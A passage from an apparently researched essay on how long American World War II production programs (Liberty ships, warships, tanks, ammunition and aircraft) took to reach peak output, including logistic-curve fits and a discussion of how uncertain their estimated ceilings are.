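Ordinary production never came near this speed. *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships*, a page from the preserved Liberty ship SS John W. Brown, gives 28 days as the best time at Bethlehem-Fairfield, the Baltimore yard that built the *Patrick Henry*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives 21 days as the minimum for any Liberty ship, so it apparently left the exhibition ships out of its tables.

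### When steel replaced slipways as the limit

In 1937 the country had ten yards able to build large oceangoing ships, with 46 slipways in total, and naval construction occupied half of the slipways. The emergency program added 14 slipways for the British order and 51, at seven yards, for the first 200 Liberty ships. As Congress funded more ships during 1941, the Commission mostly enlarged yards it had already planned. By mid-October it had contracts for 131 new slipways, including some for its older program of faster ships. It awarded more Liberty contracts that month.

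The largest jump in the targets came after Pearl Harbor. In the autumn of 1941 the Commission had expected to deliver about 13 million tons over the next two years. Roosevelt raised the goal to 18 million in January 1942 and to 24 million in February. Land doubted that the existing yards could meet this goal, so the Commission ordered more slipways, at Kaiser's yards on the West Coast and at new sites in California, Rhode Island, Georgia and Florida. It also gave Andrew Higgins, a New Orleans boatbuilder, a contract for a yard with four moving assembly lines.

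According to Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 2* (2021), this expansion was large enough that planners expected steel and engines, rather than yards, to run short in 1943. In its report for the year to June 1942, the Commission likewise named the allocation of material and equipment as the new limit.

Two decisions that summer show the change. In late June Roosevelt asked for another 3.4 million tons in 1943, but the agencies kept the goal at 24 million because they did not have the steel. In July the Commission canceled the Higgins contract. Time reported that the reason was a lack of steel, and that the Commission was abandoning $10 million of preliminary work on a $65 million yard. Steel was probably not the only reason. The yard's projected costs kept rising, it was further from completion than the others, and the Commission gave the yard's untried method only a 50 percent chance of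 working.

Merchant shipbuilders competed with the Navy for materials. Ten days after Pearl Harbor, the board that ranked military orders stopped giving merchant ships equal priority with warships, and late deliveries of steel plate and engines repeatedly held up launches in 1942. The Liberty design only partly solved this problem. The Commission had chosen an old-fashioned steam engine for the ships because factories that made no turbines or gears for the Navy could build it.

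In the first half of 1942 the yards delivered only 2.5 million tons, less than a third of the year's goal of 8 million. They still met the goal, and over 1942 and 1943 they delivered 27.4 million tons. That is almost exactly the planned 24 million plus the 3.4 million that planners had thought impossible for lack of steel. Steel was short in the summer of 1942, but the shortage poorly predicted how much the industry could build over the next eighteen months.

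### The peak

In December 1943 the Commission's yards delivered 2,056,500 deadweight tons, counting every type of ship the Commission bought, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Liberty ships made up about 70 percent of the year's tonnage. Their number also peaked in 1943, at 1,232, compared with 542 in 1942 and roughly 720 in 1944.

Measuring to the peak month overstates how long production took to build up. Deliveries jumped from 1.70 million tons in November 1943 to 2.06 million in December, then fell to 1.21 million in January. The yards probably hurried to deliver ships before the end of the year, since December and January averaged 1.63 million, about the same as the preceding months. Deliveries had been roughly level since May 1943, when they reached 1.79 million. That was 27 months after the first appropriation and seven months before the peak.

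Tonnage fell in 1944 mainly because the government wanted different ships. By the end of 1943 American construction had replaced the Allies' shipping losses, and the Commission switched many yards to military transports and the Victory ship, a faster freighter. Both needed many more hours of labor than a Liberty ship, according to the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30 1944* (1945). Military types also carry little cargo for their size. Deadweight tonnage fell by 15 percent from 1943 to 1944 while the weight of the ships themselves rose slightly, so demand largely set the peak in cargo capacity.

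The merchant fleet took longer to grow than shipyard output did. The American fleet shrank from nearly 12 million tons in December 1941 to about 11.75 million in July 1942, seventeen months after the first appropriation, because submarines were sinking ships faster than the yards could replace them. It then grew to about 20 million tons over the next twelve months.

### Warships

The Two-Ocean Navy Act, which Roosevelt signed on 19 July 1940, authorized expanding the Navy by about 70 percent, but most of the money came later. On 9 September, the day a further defense appropriation became law, the Navy ordered eight *Essex*-class aircraft carriers under the Act. The first to enter service was the *Lexington*, in February 1943, 29 months after the order.

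The table compares it with the *Essex* itself and with the *Nicholas*, the first *Fletcher*-class destroyer to enter service. The Navy had ordered both shortly before the Act. For warships, "completed" means commissioned.

| Ship | Ordered | Keel laid | Completed | Months from keel to completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Patrick Henry*, Liberty ship | Spring 1941 | April 1941 | December 1941 | 8 |
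| *Nicholas*, destroyer | Mid-1940 | March 1941 | June 1942 | 15 |
| *Lexington*, carrier | September 1940 | July 1941 | February 1943 | 19 |
| *Essex*, carrier | July 1940 | April 1941 | December 1942 | 20 |

The *Lexington* took 19 months longer than the *Patrick Henry* from funding to completion. About eight of those months came before the keel was laid, and the other eleven came during construction. Before laying a keel, warship builders had to prepare far more drawings, order armor and turbines, and often wait for a slipway of the right size.

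Naval deliveries also peaked later, in 1944 at the earliest, which was at least 40 months after the September 1940 appropriation. Annual figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics show that the tonnage of new naval vessels delivered was about 30 percent greater in 1944 than in 1943.

The first ships of each type took different amounts of time to build mostly because of what the builders had to put into the hull. Lack of money or priority is an unlikely explanation for the gap, because the Navy started earlier and usually had first call on materials. Practice made later Liberty ships much faster to build, but it cannot explain a difference between the first ships of each type.

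The Victory ship offers a closer comparison, since yards built it both as a freighter and as a troop transport with a similar exterior. The first 36 transports took an average of 1,526,000 hours of labor each, 80 percent more than the 74 freighters of the most common cargo version. Edgar Kaiser of Oregon Shipbuilding testified in the Truman Committee's *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944) that converting ships to troop carriers on the production line could leave five or six thousand people with nothing to do. Yards usually finished Liberty ships intended as troop carriers as freighters first, then sent them to other yards for conversion, even though workers there had to tear out some of what the first yard had just installed.

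## How long did US tanks and ammunition take?

Tank deliveries peaked in December 1942, 30 months after the first appropriation act of June 1940 and more than a year before aircraft deliveries peaked. Deliveries of small-arms ammunition (cartridges for weapons such as rifles and machine guns) peaked in July 1943, 37 months after the act. Artillery ammunition deliveries kept rising until April 1945, 58 months after the act. The monthly figures come from Crawford and Cook's *Procurement* (1952), a statistical volume of the Army's official history.

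Most of that spread probably came from changes in what the Army ordered, because all three programs were already delivering large quantities by the summer of 1942. The table gives deliveries in millions of dollars. The Army priced each item at a fixed unit cost, so the figures reflect changes in quantity but not in price.

| Quarter | Tanks | Small-arms ammunition | Artillery ammunition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
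| 1942, first | 179 | 44 | 182 |
| second | 263 | 102 | 286 |
| third | 415 | 163 | 356 |
| fourth | 584 | 190 | 354 |
| 1943, first | 492 | 237 | 383 |
| second | 548 | 293 | 364 |
| third | 487 | 313 | 410 |
| fourth | 307 | 265 | 524 |
| 1944, first | 257 | 174 | 526 |
| second | 317 | 109 | 577 |
| third | 344 | 93 | 594 |
| fourth | 446 | 96 | 641 |
| 1945, first | 475 | 125 | 781 |
| second | 413 | 142 | 753 |

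### The Detroit tank arsenal

In the summer of 1940 the Army's armored force existed mostly on paper. William Knudsen, the government's production chief, asked Chrysler's president, K. T. Keller, whether his company could build tanks. Keller said yes, although Chrysler's engineers had never seen a tank until they visited an Army arsenal in Illinois to collect the drawings. *Enough and On Time* (Bos and Talbot, 2001) reports that the Army and Chrysler signed a contract on 15 August. The government would spend $21 million to build and equip a plant outside Detroit, and Chrysler would run it and charge $33,500 per tank.

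Chrysler feared owning a large factory with no orders after the emergency, as did the aircraft makers, who were still refusing to sign contracts that August. Chrysler also wanted to keep the idle space in its own plants for cars. Government ownership addressed both concerns, which probably helps explain why the company signed so early.

| Event at the Detroit arsenal | Date | Months since the contract |
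| --- | --- | --- |
| Army and Chrysler sign the contract | 15 August 1940 | 0 |
| Ground preparation begins | 11 September 1940 | 1 |
| Workers start moving in heavy machinery | Late January 1941 | 5 |
| First tank delivered | 24 April 1941 | 8 |
| 500th tank shipped | Early December 1941 | 16 |
| 2,000th tank delivered | April 1942 | 20 |
| M4 Sherman replaces the M3 | July 1942 | 23 |
| Record month | December 1942 | 28 |

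WW2DB's *Detroit Arsenal Tank Plant* gives the same dates for the contract, the first tank and the record month, but lists 896 tanks for that month, about 1 percent fewer than Bos and Talbot's 907.

Chrysler went from contract to first tank in eight months, less than half the average time to a first plane at a new aircraft assembly plant. It saved time by doing several jobs at once. While builders put up the steel frame over the winter, engineers planned the layout of more than 1,000 machine tools and built a pilot tank. Workers installed machinery before the last wall was up, and for several weeks a steam locomotive heated the building because the power plant was unfinished. Chrysler did this even though it had started with drawings for the M2A1 tank, which became obsolete before production began, and had to switch to the larger M3.

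But the first delivery was a poor guide to how much the plant could produce. The pilot tank had first moved under its own power only two weeks earlier, and the plant employed 230 hourly workers. The plant took more than seven months to ship its first 500 tanks, or about 70 a month. It shipped the next 1,500 in less than five months, or over 300 a month. By late 1942 it had almost 5,400 workers.

The arsenal took 27 months from the start of ground preparation to reach its record month. An average aircraft assembly plant took 31 months to reach full operation, so most of the arsenal's large lead at first delivery had disappeared by the peak. The comparison is a little unfair to Chrysler, because the plant that set the record was larger than the one in the contract, after construction of a second assembly bay started in March 1942.

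The arsenal's dates also cover only the last stage of making a tank. More than 700 suppliers sent it parts, and sudden design changes could interrupt deliveries. Keller recalled after the war that the plant never had all the machine tools and equipment its schedules required.

### Why tank output fell

The national figures for tanks fluctuated in the winter of 1942–43, much as those for merchant ships did a year later. Deliveries rose from $169 million in November 1942 to $261 million in December, then dropped to $133 million in January, probably because factories had rushed to finish tanks before the end of the year. Deliveries averaged $181 million a month from February to August 1943, fell to about $102 million in October, and reached a low of $78 million in February 1944, 30 percent of the December 1942 peak.

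The government had begun cutting the program just before the peak. A news report of 24 November 1942, printed in New Zealand as *U.S. War Production*, said officials had approved a sharp cut in tanks, heavy artillery and ammunition to free materials for aircraft and ships. Weapons were piling up in the United States because there were too few ships to carry them overseas, and military planners were putting more emphasis on air power. Output still rose the next month, presumably because factories were finishing tanks already started.

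Six months later the Army still had more tanks coming than it could use. In a May 1943 memorandum, *The Presidents Personal Representative (Harriman) to Prime Minister Churchill*, Averell Harriman, Roosevelt's personal representative in London, told Winston Churchill that the United States faced "a substantial overproduction of Sherman tanks".

Demand had fallen quickly. In November 1942 the British had asked for about 17,000 Shermans, equal to four-fifths of all the medium tanks American factories would deliver in 1943. The Americans said they would fall some 4,000 short. The British urged them to expand production, but the U.S. Army refused. Then the Soviet Union stopped asking for tanks, which left enough to supply the missing 4,000, but by then the British Army had lowered its estimates and no longer wanted them.

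Harriman asked Churchill to cut British tank production by 2,000 to 4,000 a year and order American tanks instead. He argued that a further cut in American output would put thousands of people out of work, and that the President would find it hard to explain why factories advertised as a great achievement were partly idle. Harriman was asking for a favor, so he had reason to stress the surplus. But the surplus was politically awkward to admit, and the later fall in deliveries supports his account. By July the British had agreed to take 3,000 extra tanks, which brought their total request for 1944 to 8,500.

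Before officials cut the tank program, output was limited by how many tanks factories could supply. Roosevelt's goal for 1942 was 45,000 tanks, and factories delivered 24,997. The value of deliveries suggests that they had delivered only about 17,500 by the end of October, so they were far behind schedule weeks before officials approved the cut. In 1943, factories delivered 29,497 tanks against a goal of 75,000, but by then the Army wanted far fewer than the original goal.

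Shortages in the wider economy were one reason for the cut. Crawford and Cook write that a lack of labor, materials and plants slowed the growth of total Army procurement in 1943. Total deliveries to the War Department still rose by 25 percent between December 1942 and December 1943, while tank deliveries fell by 61 percent. Because the country could not make everything at once, the government decided that it needed ships and planes more than additional tanks, and tank factories lost orders.

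Self-propelled guns, many of them built on tank chassis, made up for only part of the fall in tank deliveries. Their deliveries rose from $234 million in 1942 to $825 million in 1943. But combined deliveries of tanks and self-propelled guns were $327 million in December 1942 and did not exceed $264 million in any month of 1943.

When the Army wanted more tanks, monthly deliveries rose from $78 million in February 1944 to $172 million in March 1945, so the earlier fall had not come from a permanent loss of capacity.

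New tank models took much longer to arrive than additional Shermans. In May 1943 Harriman expected a new series, the T20, to be in full production by the early spring of 1944. Factories delivered only about 340 T23, T25 and T26 tanks, all from that series, in 1944. The T26, which became the M26 Pershing, reached volume production in 1945, too late to see much fighting.

### What a demand-limited peak does to a lag

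A cut in orders shortens the measured lag between funding and peak output. For example, a factory might be able to reach 600 tanks a month after 24 months and 1,000 a month after 36. If the buyer cuts its orders in month 24, the recorded peak comes at 24 months. A forecaster could conclude that the factory expanded unusually fast, when it had stopped at 60 percent of its potential output.

Late orders make the lag look longer. If the same buyer wants only 600 tanks a month until month 40, then asks for as many as possible, the peak might come in month 50. The recorded lag would then be twice as long for the same factory.

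The 30-month lag for tanks therefore shows only that the industry could reach its December 1942 rate within that time. That rate included a year-end rush, so the average of $181 million a month from February to August 1943 is a better guide to what factories could sustain. Deliveries first reached half that average in June 1942, 24 months after the first appropriation act, and were within 7 percent of it in November, after 29 months.

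The Detroit arsenal also had spare capacity after its record month. In 1943, its best year, it delivered 6,612 tanks, an average of 551 a month. That is about 60 percent of its December 1942 deliveries, although the December rate may have been too high to sustain all year.

### Building an ammunition industry

Chrysler could draw on hundreds of existing suppliers for tank parts, but ammunition production had no comparable industry to draw on. According to Whitfield (1993), in *The Ammunition Production Base*, the Army had six arsenals before the war, and only one could make anything other than small-arms ammunition. Only six American companies had people experienced in making explosives and propellants (the powders that drive a shell or bullet out of the gun). Civilian factories could not easily convert to this work, and the only similar commercial product was sporting cartridges.

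The government therefore paid for new plants and hired companies to run them, as it did for the Detroit arsenal. Congress authorized 112 ammunition plants, of which 84 were built, along with thirteen plants for small-arms ammunition. A quarter of the authorized plants were never built, so counting authorizations overstates the resulting capacity.

The date of the first funding is less clear. Whitfield says that Congress authorized $3 billion for explosives and propellant plants in 1939. That is probably a year too early, since the country had barely begun to rearm by then. Crawford and Cook date the act that funded "expediting production" to 26 June 1940. Small preparations began earlier. Bokel and Clark explain in *Acquisition in World War II* that a June 1938 law let the Army place "educational orders", trial contracts that taught companies how to make weapons. In June 1940 another law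 let the government advance up to 30 percent of a contract's price, so that a company could buy land and equipment before delivering anything.

Ammunition plants were also harder to build quickly than barracks. The military used temporary buildings where it could because they were cheap and quick, but some specialized facilities needed permanent construction, according to R. Christopher Goodwin and Associates' *Historic Context for Department of Defense World War II Permanent Construction* (1997).

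Lake City, near Independence, Missouri, was one of the small-arms plants. *The World War II Ordnance Department's Government-Owned Contractor-Operated (GOCO) Industrial Facilities* (Shaffer, Crown and Eliason, 1996) documents its construction in 1941. By the end of that year, at most 18 months after the June 1940 acts, it had equipment for making primers, the small charges that ignite the powder in a cartridge. The plant made .30-caliber and .50-caliber ammunition during the war and went on standby in 1945.

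National deliveries of small-arms ammunition rose tenfold in 18 months, from $11 million in January 1942 to $110 million in July 1943. Lake City's design may suggest why growth was so fast. Its workers shaped the brass cases, made the primers, and assembled and inspected the cartridges on one site, so a single new plant could add nearly the whole production chain.

### Why the plants had to arrive together

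Artillery ammunition needed more separate plants. A machine shop forges the steel body of a high-explosive shell and cuts it to size. A chemical plant makes the explosive, often TNT, which is made from toluene, nitric acid (itself made from ammonia) and oleum, a very strong form of sulfuric acid. Another plant makes the smokeless powder that fires the shell. A loading plant then fills the shell body with explosive and packs the finished ammunition.

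The fifty plants that Congress authorized in 1941 followed this chain, by Whitfield's count.

| Type of plant | Number authorized in 1941 |
| --- | --- |
| Loading, assembly and packing of shells and bombs | 23 |
| Ammonia, oleum, magnesium and ammonium picrate | 12 |
| TNT | 9 |
| Smokeless powder | 4 |
| RDX, a more powerful explosive | 2 |

The slowest stage limits the output of the whole chain. Suppose machine shops can make 100,000 shell bodies a month and loading plants can fill as many, but the TNT plants supply enough for only 60,000. The Army gets 60,000 shells, and 40,000 empty bodies go into storage each month. The last stage to be ready also determines when production can start. If the machine shops are ready after 10 months, the TNT plants after 14 and the loading plants after 18, the first finished shell appears after 18 months at the earliest.

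Powder and explosives plants must have been producing in quantity by the first half of 1942, about two years after the first appropriation act. Artillery ammunition deliveries rose 57 percent from the first quarter of that year to the second, and the few prewar producers could hardly have supplied enough for that increase.

Mustard gas production peaked before deliveries of the mortar shells that carried it. The Army bought about 175 million pounds of the gas, nearly all in 1942 and 1943 and none afterward, according to Crawford and Cook. But it received three-quarters of the mustard shells for its 4.2-inch mortars in 1944. Some of the gas went into other shells and bombs, and the Army may have wanted a reserve, so the gap doesn't prove bad planning. Still, a lag measured to peak gas production would be at least a year shorter than one measured to peak shell deliveries.

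Deliveries of guns and their ammunition could also diverge. In 1943 deliveries of heavy field artillery rose to 2.6 times their 1942 value, while deliveries of ammunition for these guns fell by 18 percent. Monthly deliveries of the heavy shells then had to quadruple, from $13 million in December 1943 to $54 million in December 1944.

### Why shells peaked so late

Demand probably limited peak production of small-arms ammunition, as with tanks. Deliveries fell by 73 percent between July 1943 and August 1944, then rose again in 1945. A shortage of labor or metal could have slowed production, but is unlikely to have caused such a large drop while other Army deliveries held steady.

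Artillery ammunition deliveries nearly doubled between the first and third quarters of 1942, then stayed roughly level for a year. This leveling off began before the November cuts, so a lack of orders cannot explain all of it. Deliveries grew again from the second half of 1943 until the spring of 1945.

Deliveries of heavy shells changed the most. They fell from $67 million a quarter at the end of 1942 to $36 million a year later, then rose sixfold to $214 million in the second quarter of 1945. The most likely reason for the rise is that American armies were by then fighting across western Europe and using far more ammunition than planners had expected in 1942.

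Ammunition output peaked in April 1945, just before Germany surrendered on 8 May. The end of the war in Europe stopped output from growing further, so the plants may never have reached their limit. The first plateau is a better guide than the peak to when a new ammunition industry can deliver in quantity. Deliveries reached that plateau in the third quarter of 1942, 25 to 27 months after the first appropriation act, at a little under half the rate of early 1945.

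## What shape did the production ramps have?

The table compares five American programs. Numbers in parentheses are months since the funding decision.

| Program | Funding decision | First delivery | Half of peak | Peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military aircraft | 13 June 1940 | Already in production | November 1942 (29) | March 1944 (45) |
| Merchant ships | 6 February 1941 | December 1941 (10) | September 1942 (19) | December 1943 (34) |
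| Tanks | 13 June 1940 | April 1941 (10) | June 1942 (24) | December 1942 (30) |
| Small-arms ammunition | 13 June 1940 | Already in production | Third quarter of 1942 (25–27) | July 1943 (37) |
| Artillery ammunition | 13 June 1940 | Already in production, on a small scale | Third quarter of 1943 (37–39) | April 1945 (58) |

The first deliveries are the first Liberty ships and the first tank from the Detroit arsenal. "Half of peak" is approximate for every program except aircraft. For ships, it means 1 million tons a month, slightly less than half of the December 1943 figure. For tanks, it means half of the February to August 1943 average, because the peak month included a year-end rush. For ammunition, it means half of the best quarter.

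In every program, output reached half of its peak level more than halfway through the time from funding to peak. Four of the five programs took 19 to 29 months from funding to reach that level, while the time to peak ranged from 30 to 58 months. The times to peak varied more, probably because demand limited several of the peaks.

### The logistic curve

The simplest formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

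r(t) = K / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

Here r(t) is the rate of output at time t, in planes per year, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. K is the ceiling, the rate that output approaches but never reaches. When output is far below the ceiling, it multiplies by exp(k) each year, where k is the growth rate. The midpoint m is the date when output reaches half of K and is rising fastest.

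*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) derives the formula from the assumption that growth per year equals k × r × (1 − r/K). The k × r term makes growth proportional to current size, and the bracket slows it as r nears the ceiling, K. Something at a quarter of its ceiling grows at three-quarters of its original percentage rate, and something at 90 percent of its ceiling grows at a tenth of it. American aircraft output roughly followed this pattern. According to *The Production Record*, deliveries grew by 222 percent in 1941, 146 percent in 1942, 80 percent in 1943 and 12 percent in 1944.

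### Fitting the curve to aircraft

The official history gives annual rates of 29,000 planes in December 1941, 65,000 in December 1942 and 105,000 in December 1943. These three points are enough to find the three unknowns, K, k and m. The calculation is easiest with reciprocals, because 1/r = 1/K + (1/K) × exp(−k(t − m)) is a constant plus a term that shrinks by the same factor every year.

1. In millions of planes a year, the three rates are 0.029, 0.065 and 0.105. Their reciprocals are 34.483, 15.385 and 9.524.
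2. The reciprocal falls by 19.098 in the first year and by 5.861 in the second. The ratio of the two falls, 0.3069, equals exp(−k), so k is about 1.18 a year.
3. If the falls keep shrinking by that factor, all the falls after December 1943 add up to 5.861 × 0.3069 / (1 − 0.3069) = 2.595. Subtracting this from 9.524 leaves 6.929, which is 1/K. The ceiling K is therefore about 0.144 million, or 144,000 planes a year.
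4. In December 1941, K/r − 1 was 3.98. This equals exp(k × m) if m counts years from that month. The natural logarithm of 3.98 is 1.38, and dividing by 1.18 gives 1.17 years, so the midpoint m falls in February 1943.

A growth rate of 1.18 means that output would roughly triple each year while it was still far below the ceiling.

The area under the curve over a calendar year is the output the fit implies for that year. The next table compares this implied output with actual deliveries, which the fit did not use.

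| Year | Fitted output | Actual output | Fit compared with actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1940 | 6,500 | 6,028 | 8% too high |
| 1941 | 19,100 | 19,433 | 2% too low |
| 1942 | 47,200 | 47,836 | 1% too low |
| 1943 | 87,400 | 85,898 | 2% too high |
| 1944 | 119,800 | 96,318 | 24% too high |

The match up to 1943 is very close, but 1942 and 1943 are a weak test because they lie between the three points, where almost any smooth line through the points would do well. Two straight lines joining the points give 48,500 planes for 1942 and 86,600 for 1943, also within 2 percent of the actual totals. The support for an S-curve comes mainly from 1940 and 1941, which lie before the first point, because the logistic still comes close there. Extending the 1942 straight line back from December 1941 would give negative output a year earlier.

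*A.W.P.D.-42 Aircraft Production*, part of a 1942 Army air staff plan, assumes a straight-line rise in production through 1943, while noting that the true rate was "parabolic" and depended on many technical factors. This assumption caused little error. A straight line from actual deliveries in January 1943 to those in January 1944 gives 6,890 planes for July 1943, when factories delivered 7,329. An S-curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, so planners can often ignore the curvature in the middle of a ramp.

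Aircraft output peaked in March 1944 at about 109,000 planes a year, 3 percent below the fitted rate of 113,000 and about three-quarters of the fitted ceiling. Output then fell while the fitted rate kept rising. By December 1944 factories were delivering 79,000 planes a year, compared with a fitted rate of 129,000.

A logistic curve levels off and stays level, so it can't explain why output fell by more than a quarter in nine months. Something outside the process of expansion must have caused the fall, probably the cuts in aircraft orders that year. The fit suggests that without those cuts, output would have reached 90 percent of its ceiling around the end of 1944 and kept rising into 1945.

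### How firm is the ceiling?

But the fit doesn't prove that the factories could have built 144,000 planes a year. A curve with three unknowns passes exactly through three points like these whether or not the process is really logistic, so there is no leftover error to judge it by. The fit also doesn't show why growth slowed in 1943. Labor and materials may have been running short, or planners may already have been trimming orders, and the formula gives the same K either way.

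The ceiling, K, is also very sensitive to the inputs. Lowering the December 1943 rate by 5 percent reduces K to 126,000, and raising it by 5 percent increases K to 168,000. The December 1942 rate has the opposite effect. Lowering it by 5 percent increases K to 176,000, and raising it by 5 percent reduces K to 129,000. The December 1941 rate matters less, as the same changes give a K between 138,000 and 152,000.

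Errors of this size are plausible. Levenson reports that during an influenza epidemic in December 1943, absences in airframe plants rose to about 10 percent, from about 7 percent the month before. If the extra absences reduced that month's output by 3 percent, the underlying rate was about 108,000 planes a year and K, the estimated ceiling, is about 157,000, a change of 13,000.

Other reasonable choices of data or formula change it much more. The three-month averages below use monthly deliveries from the Army Air Forces. The fits to annual totals treat each total as the mid-year rate.

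| What the fit uses | Ceiling, planes per year |
| --- | --- |
| December rates, 1941–43 | 144,000 |
| The same rates, with a Gompertz curve | 212,000 |
| November–January averages around December 1940, 1941 and 1942 | 94,000 |
| November–January averages around December 1941, 1942 and 1943 | 208,000 |
| Annual totals, 1941–43 | 131,000 |
| Annual totals, 1942–44 | 98,000 |

The Gompertz curve is another common S-curve, which approaches its ceiling more slowly. It passes through the same three points as the logistic but gives a ceiling almost 50% higher. It fits the early years worse, implying 3,500 planes in 1940 and 17,700 in 1941, so the logistic describes the first half of the ramp better. That better fit does little to show which ceiling is right, because two curves can match up to the midpoint and then diverge.

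The two rows of three-month averages show what a forecaster would have estimated at the time. At the end of January 1943, the method gives a ceiling of 94,000 planes a year, a rate that factories passed in October. A year later, the same method gives 208,000. The last row includes 1944, when the government was cutting its programs, so the fitted ceiling reflects those cuts rather than a limit on production.

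### What others have found about fitting partial curves

Forecasters in other fields have had the same problem. Sandberg and colleagues explain that early data are very informative about the growth rate but not about the ceiling, because the ceiling only affects the curve once growth starts to slow. Later data are more informative about the ceiling and less so about the growth rate.

They also give an example in which output grows exponentially until it reaches half of its ceiling and only then begins to slow. A process with a ceiling of 1 and a process with a ceiling of 5 then follow exactly the same path until output reaches 0.5, so even perfect data from before that point cannot distinguish them. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to that data will still get a definite ceiling, but it comes from the choice of formula.

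*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reaches a similar result for noisy data. In its logistic example, observations from only the early and middle parts of the curve leave an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings. The review *Forecasting* (2020) reports that some people distrust any estimate of the ceiling made before the midpoint. It adds that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow, and advises favoring the fit with the highest ceiling. The 94,000 estimate for aircraft was an error of this kind.

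The advice to wait for the midpoint is hard to follow because the midpoint is estimated from the same fit as the ceiling. The main aircraft fit puts the midpoint in February 1943, ten months before the last data point, while the later fit to three-month averages puts it in December 1943, at the last data point. Sandberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated epidemic, where the estimated midpoint stayed close to the forecast date until the true midpoint arrived.

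A logistic fit can be precise when the data cover most of the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits one to cumulative American crude oil production by the traditional method. The data cover 85 percent of the curve, and the estimated ceiling is uncertain by only 2.8 percent either way. But that precision depends on leaving out other ways of extracting oil, and on the process continuing as before. Sandberg and colleagues point out that forecasters using similar curves and plenty of data have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production, and have so far been wrong.

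For the aircraft program, the growth rate is much more reliable than the ceiling. The growth rate, k, stays between about 0.9 and 1.4 across the logistic fits to December rates and three-month averages, including the 5 percent changes. A forecast for compute could therefore use the program's early growth and timing with some confidence, but not its ceiling.

### Does airframe weight give the same answer?

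Total airframe production by weight, including spare parts, was 90 million pounds in 1941, 315 million in 1942, 759 million in 1943 and 1,101 million in 1944. A logistic curve through the first three years has a ceiling of about 1,345 million pounds a year and predicts 1,138 million for 1944. Actual output that year was 3 percent lower. If the curve is instead fitted to the number of planes, actual 1944 output is 15 percent below the prediction.

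Because the mix was shifting toward heavier planes, the cuts reduced the number of planes much more than their total weight, at least in 1944 as a whole. In Levenson's monthly figures, output by weight peaked in May 1944 at 102.4 million pounds, 47 months after the first appropriation and two months after the peak by number. By August, output by weight had fallen 8 percent from its May level.

The amount of spare capacity is also uncertain when output is measured by weight. The peak rate, in May 1944, was 91 percent of the ceiling fitted to annual totals, which suggests that the ramp was nearly complete. But a fit to the December rates of 1941, 1942 and 1943 gives a ceiling of 1,660 million pounds, and the peak was only 74 percent of that.

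### Many plants, one curve

The national production curve is the sum of the curves for individual plants, which opened at different times. Suppose a new plant takes 12 months to climb steadily from nothing to 100 planes a month and then stays there. Three plants that open together reach 300 a month after 12 months. If they open nine months apart, the total reaches 300 only after 30 months. A national ramp can therefore be slow because some plants opened late, even if every plant reached full output quickly once it opened.

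The example also shows a practical reason why early data can't determine the ceiling. During the first nine months only one plant is delivering, so output is the same whether the government later opens two more plants or twenty. The ceiling depends on decisions that have not yet affected production, including some that nobody has made.

Actual plants had less tidy records, as the Army Air Forces' figures show.

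| Plant | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curtiss-Wright, Buffalo | 1,295 | 2,523 | 4,513 | 4,885 | 3,236 |
| Boeing, Wichita | 590 | 2,062 | 2,218 | 2,732 | 1,430 |
| Martin, Omaha | 0 | 0 | 86 | 1,216 | 383 |
| Republic, Evansville | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1,131 | 3,087 |
| Bell, Atlanta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 201 |

Output at Republic's new fighter plant was still rising steeply in 1944, when output at the older Curtiss-Wright plant was already falling. Martin's Omaha plant switched from B-26 bombers to the much larger B-29 that year, so the number of planes it built fell by more than two-thirds. Boeing's Wichita plant also built fewer planes as it changed over from small trainers to B-29s. The declines at these two bomber plants are a poor measure of how much work they could do.

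Types of plane also peaked at different times. Deliveries of trainers peaked in December 1942, medium bombers in June 1943, and both heavy bombers and fighters in March 1944. Deliveries of very heavy bombers, nearly all of them B-29s, kept rising until July 1945. The Army Service Forces' *Statistical Review* records a similar spread for ground equipment. Gas masks peaked in the first quarter of 1943, rifles and other shoulder weapons in the last quarter of that year, and heavy artillery in the first quarter of 1945.

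The national figures reflect the gap between the older plants and the new ones. Monthly deliveries of aircraft rose only from 3,913 in May 1942 to 4,065 in October, then more than doubled over the next seventeen months. By Levenson's count, the number of plants or groups of plants building airframes under direct government contract rose from 21 in January 1940 to 54 in December 1942. The weight of aircraft delivered per worker fell from 46 pounds in May 1942 to 38 in January 1943, probably in part because new plants had hired many people who were not yet delivering much.

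A forecast of aircraft production from the spring of 1941 was too low because it could not account for later orders. *America rolls out the warplanes*, a news article from that time, reports that the head of the industry's trade association predicted 18,000 planes in 1941 and, under the programs then in place, 30,000 in 1942. The article also gives an estimate of 3,600 a month by the end of 1943. The forecast for 1941 was only 7 percent too low, but factories built 47,836 planes in 1942 and were delivering 8,781 a month by December 1943, more than twice the estimate. In the meantime, the United States had entered the war and Congress had funded a much larger program.

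### The Army's total did level off

The total value of deliveries to the War Department, including aircraft, followed a more complete S-curve than aircraft did. Crawford and Cook give deliveries of $0.4 billion in the third quarter of 1940, $1.7 billion in the last quarter of 1941 and $6.7 billion in the last quarter of 1942. Deliveries reached $9.2 billion in the last quarter of 1943 and stayed between $9.0 billion and $9.3 billion for six more quarters. A logistic curve through the values for the last quarters of 1941, 1942 and 1943 has a ceiling of $9.6 billion, within about 5 percent of that plateau.

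Within this steady total, deliveries to the Army Air Forces fell by 17 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 1944, while deliveries of other Army supplies rose by 14 percent. Cutbacks alone may therefore not explain why aircraft output stayed below its ceiling. The aircraft plants could probably have built more, but if total production was already near its limit, the country would have had to build less of something else to reach 144,000 planes a year.

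## Were the lags similar in other countries and other wars?

Programs in other countries and wars took about as long as the American ones of 1940 to 1945, or longer, when the government had to build most of the capacity first. Programs that could reopen existing plants restarted much faster. The table gives start and end dates for the main cases, but the end dates mark different stages, so the month counts are only roughly comparable.

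| Program | Start | End | Months | Main difference from the American programs of 1940–45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
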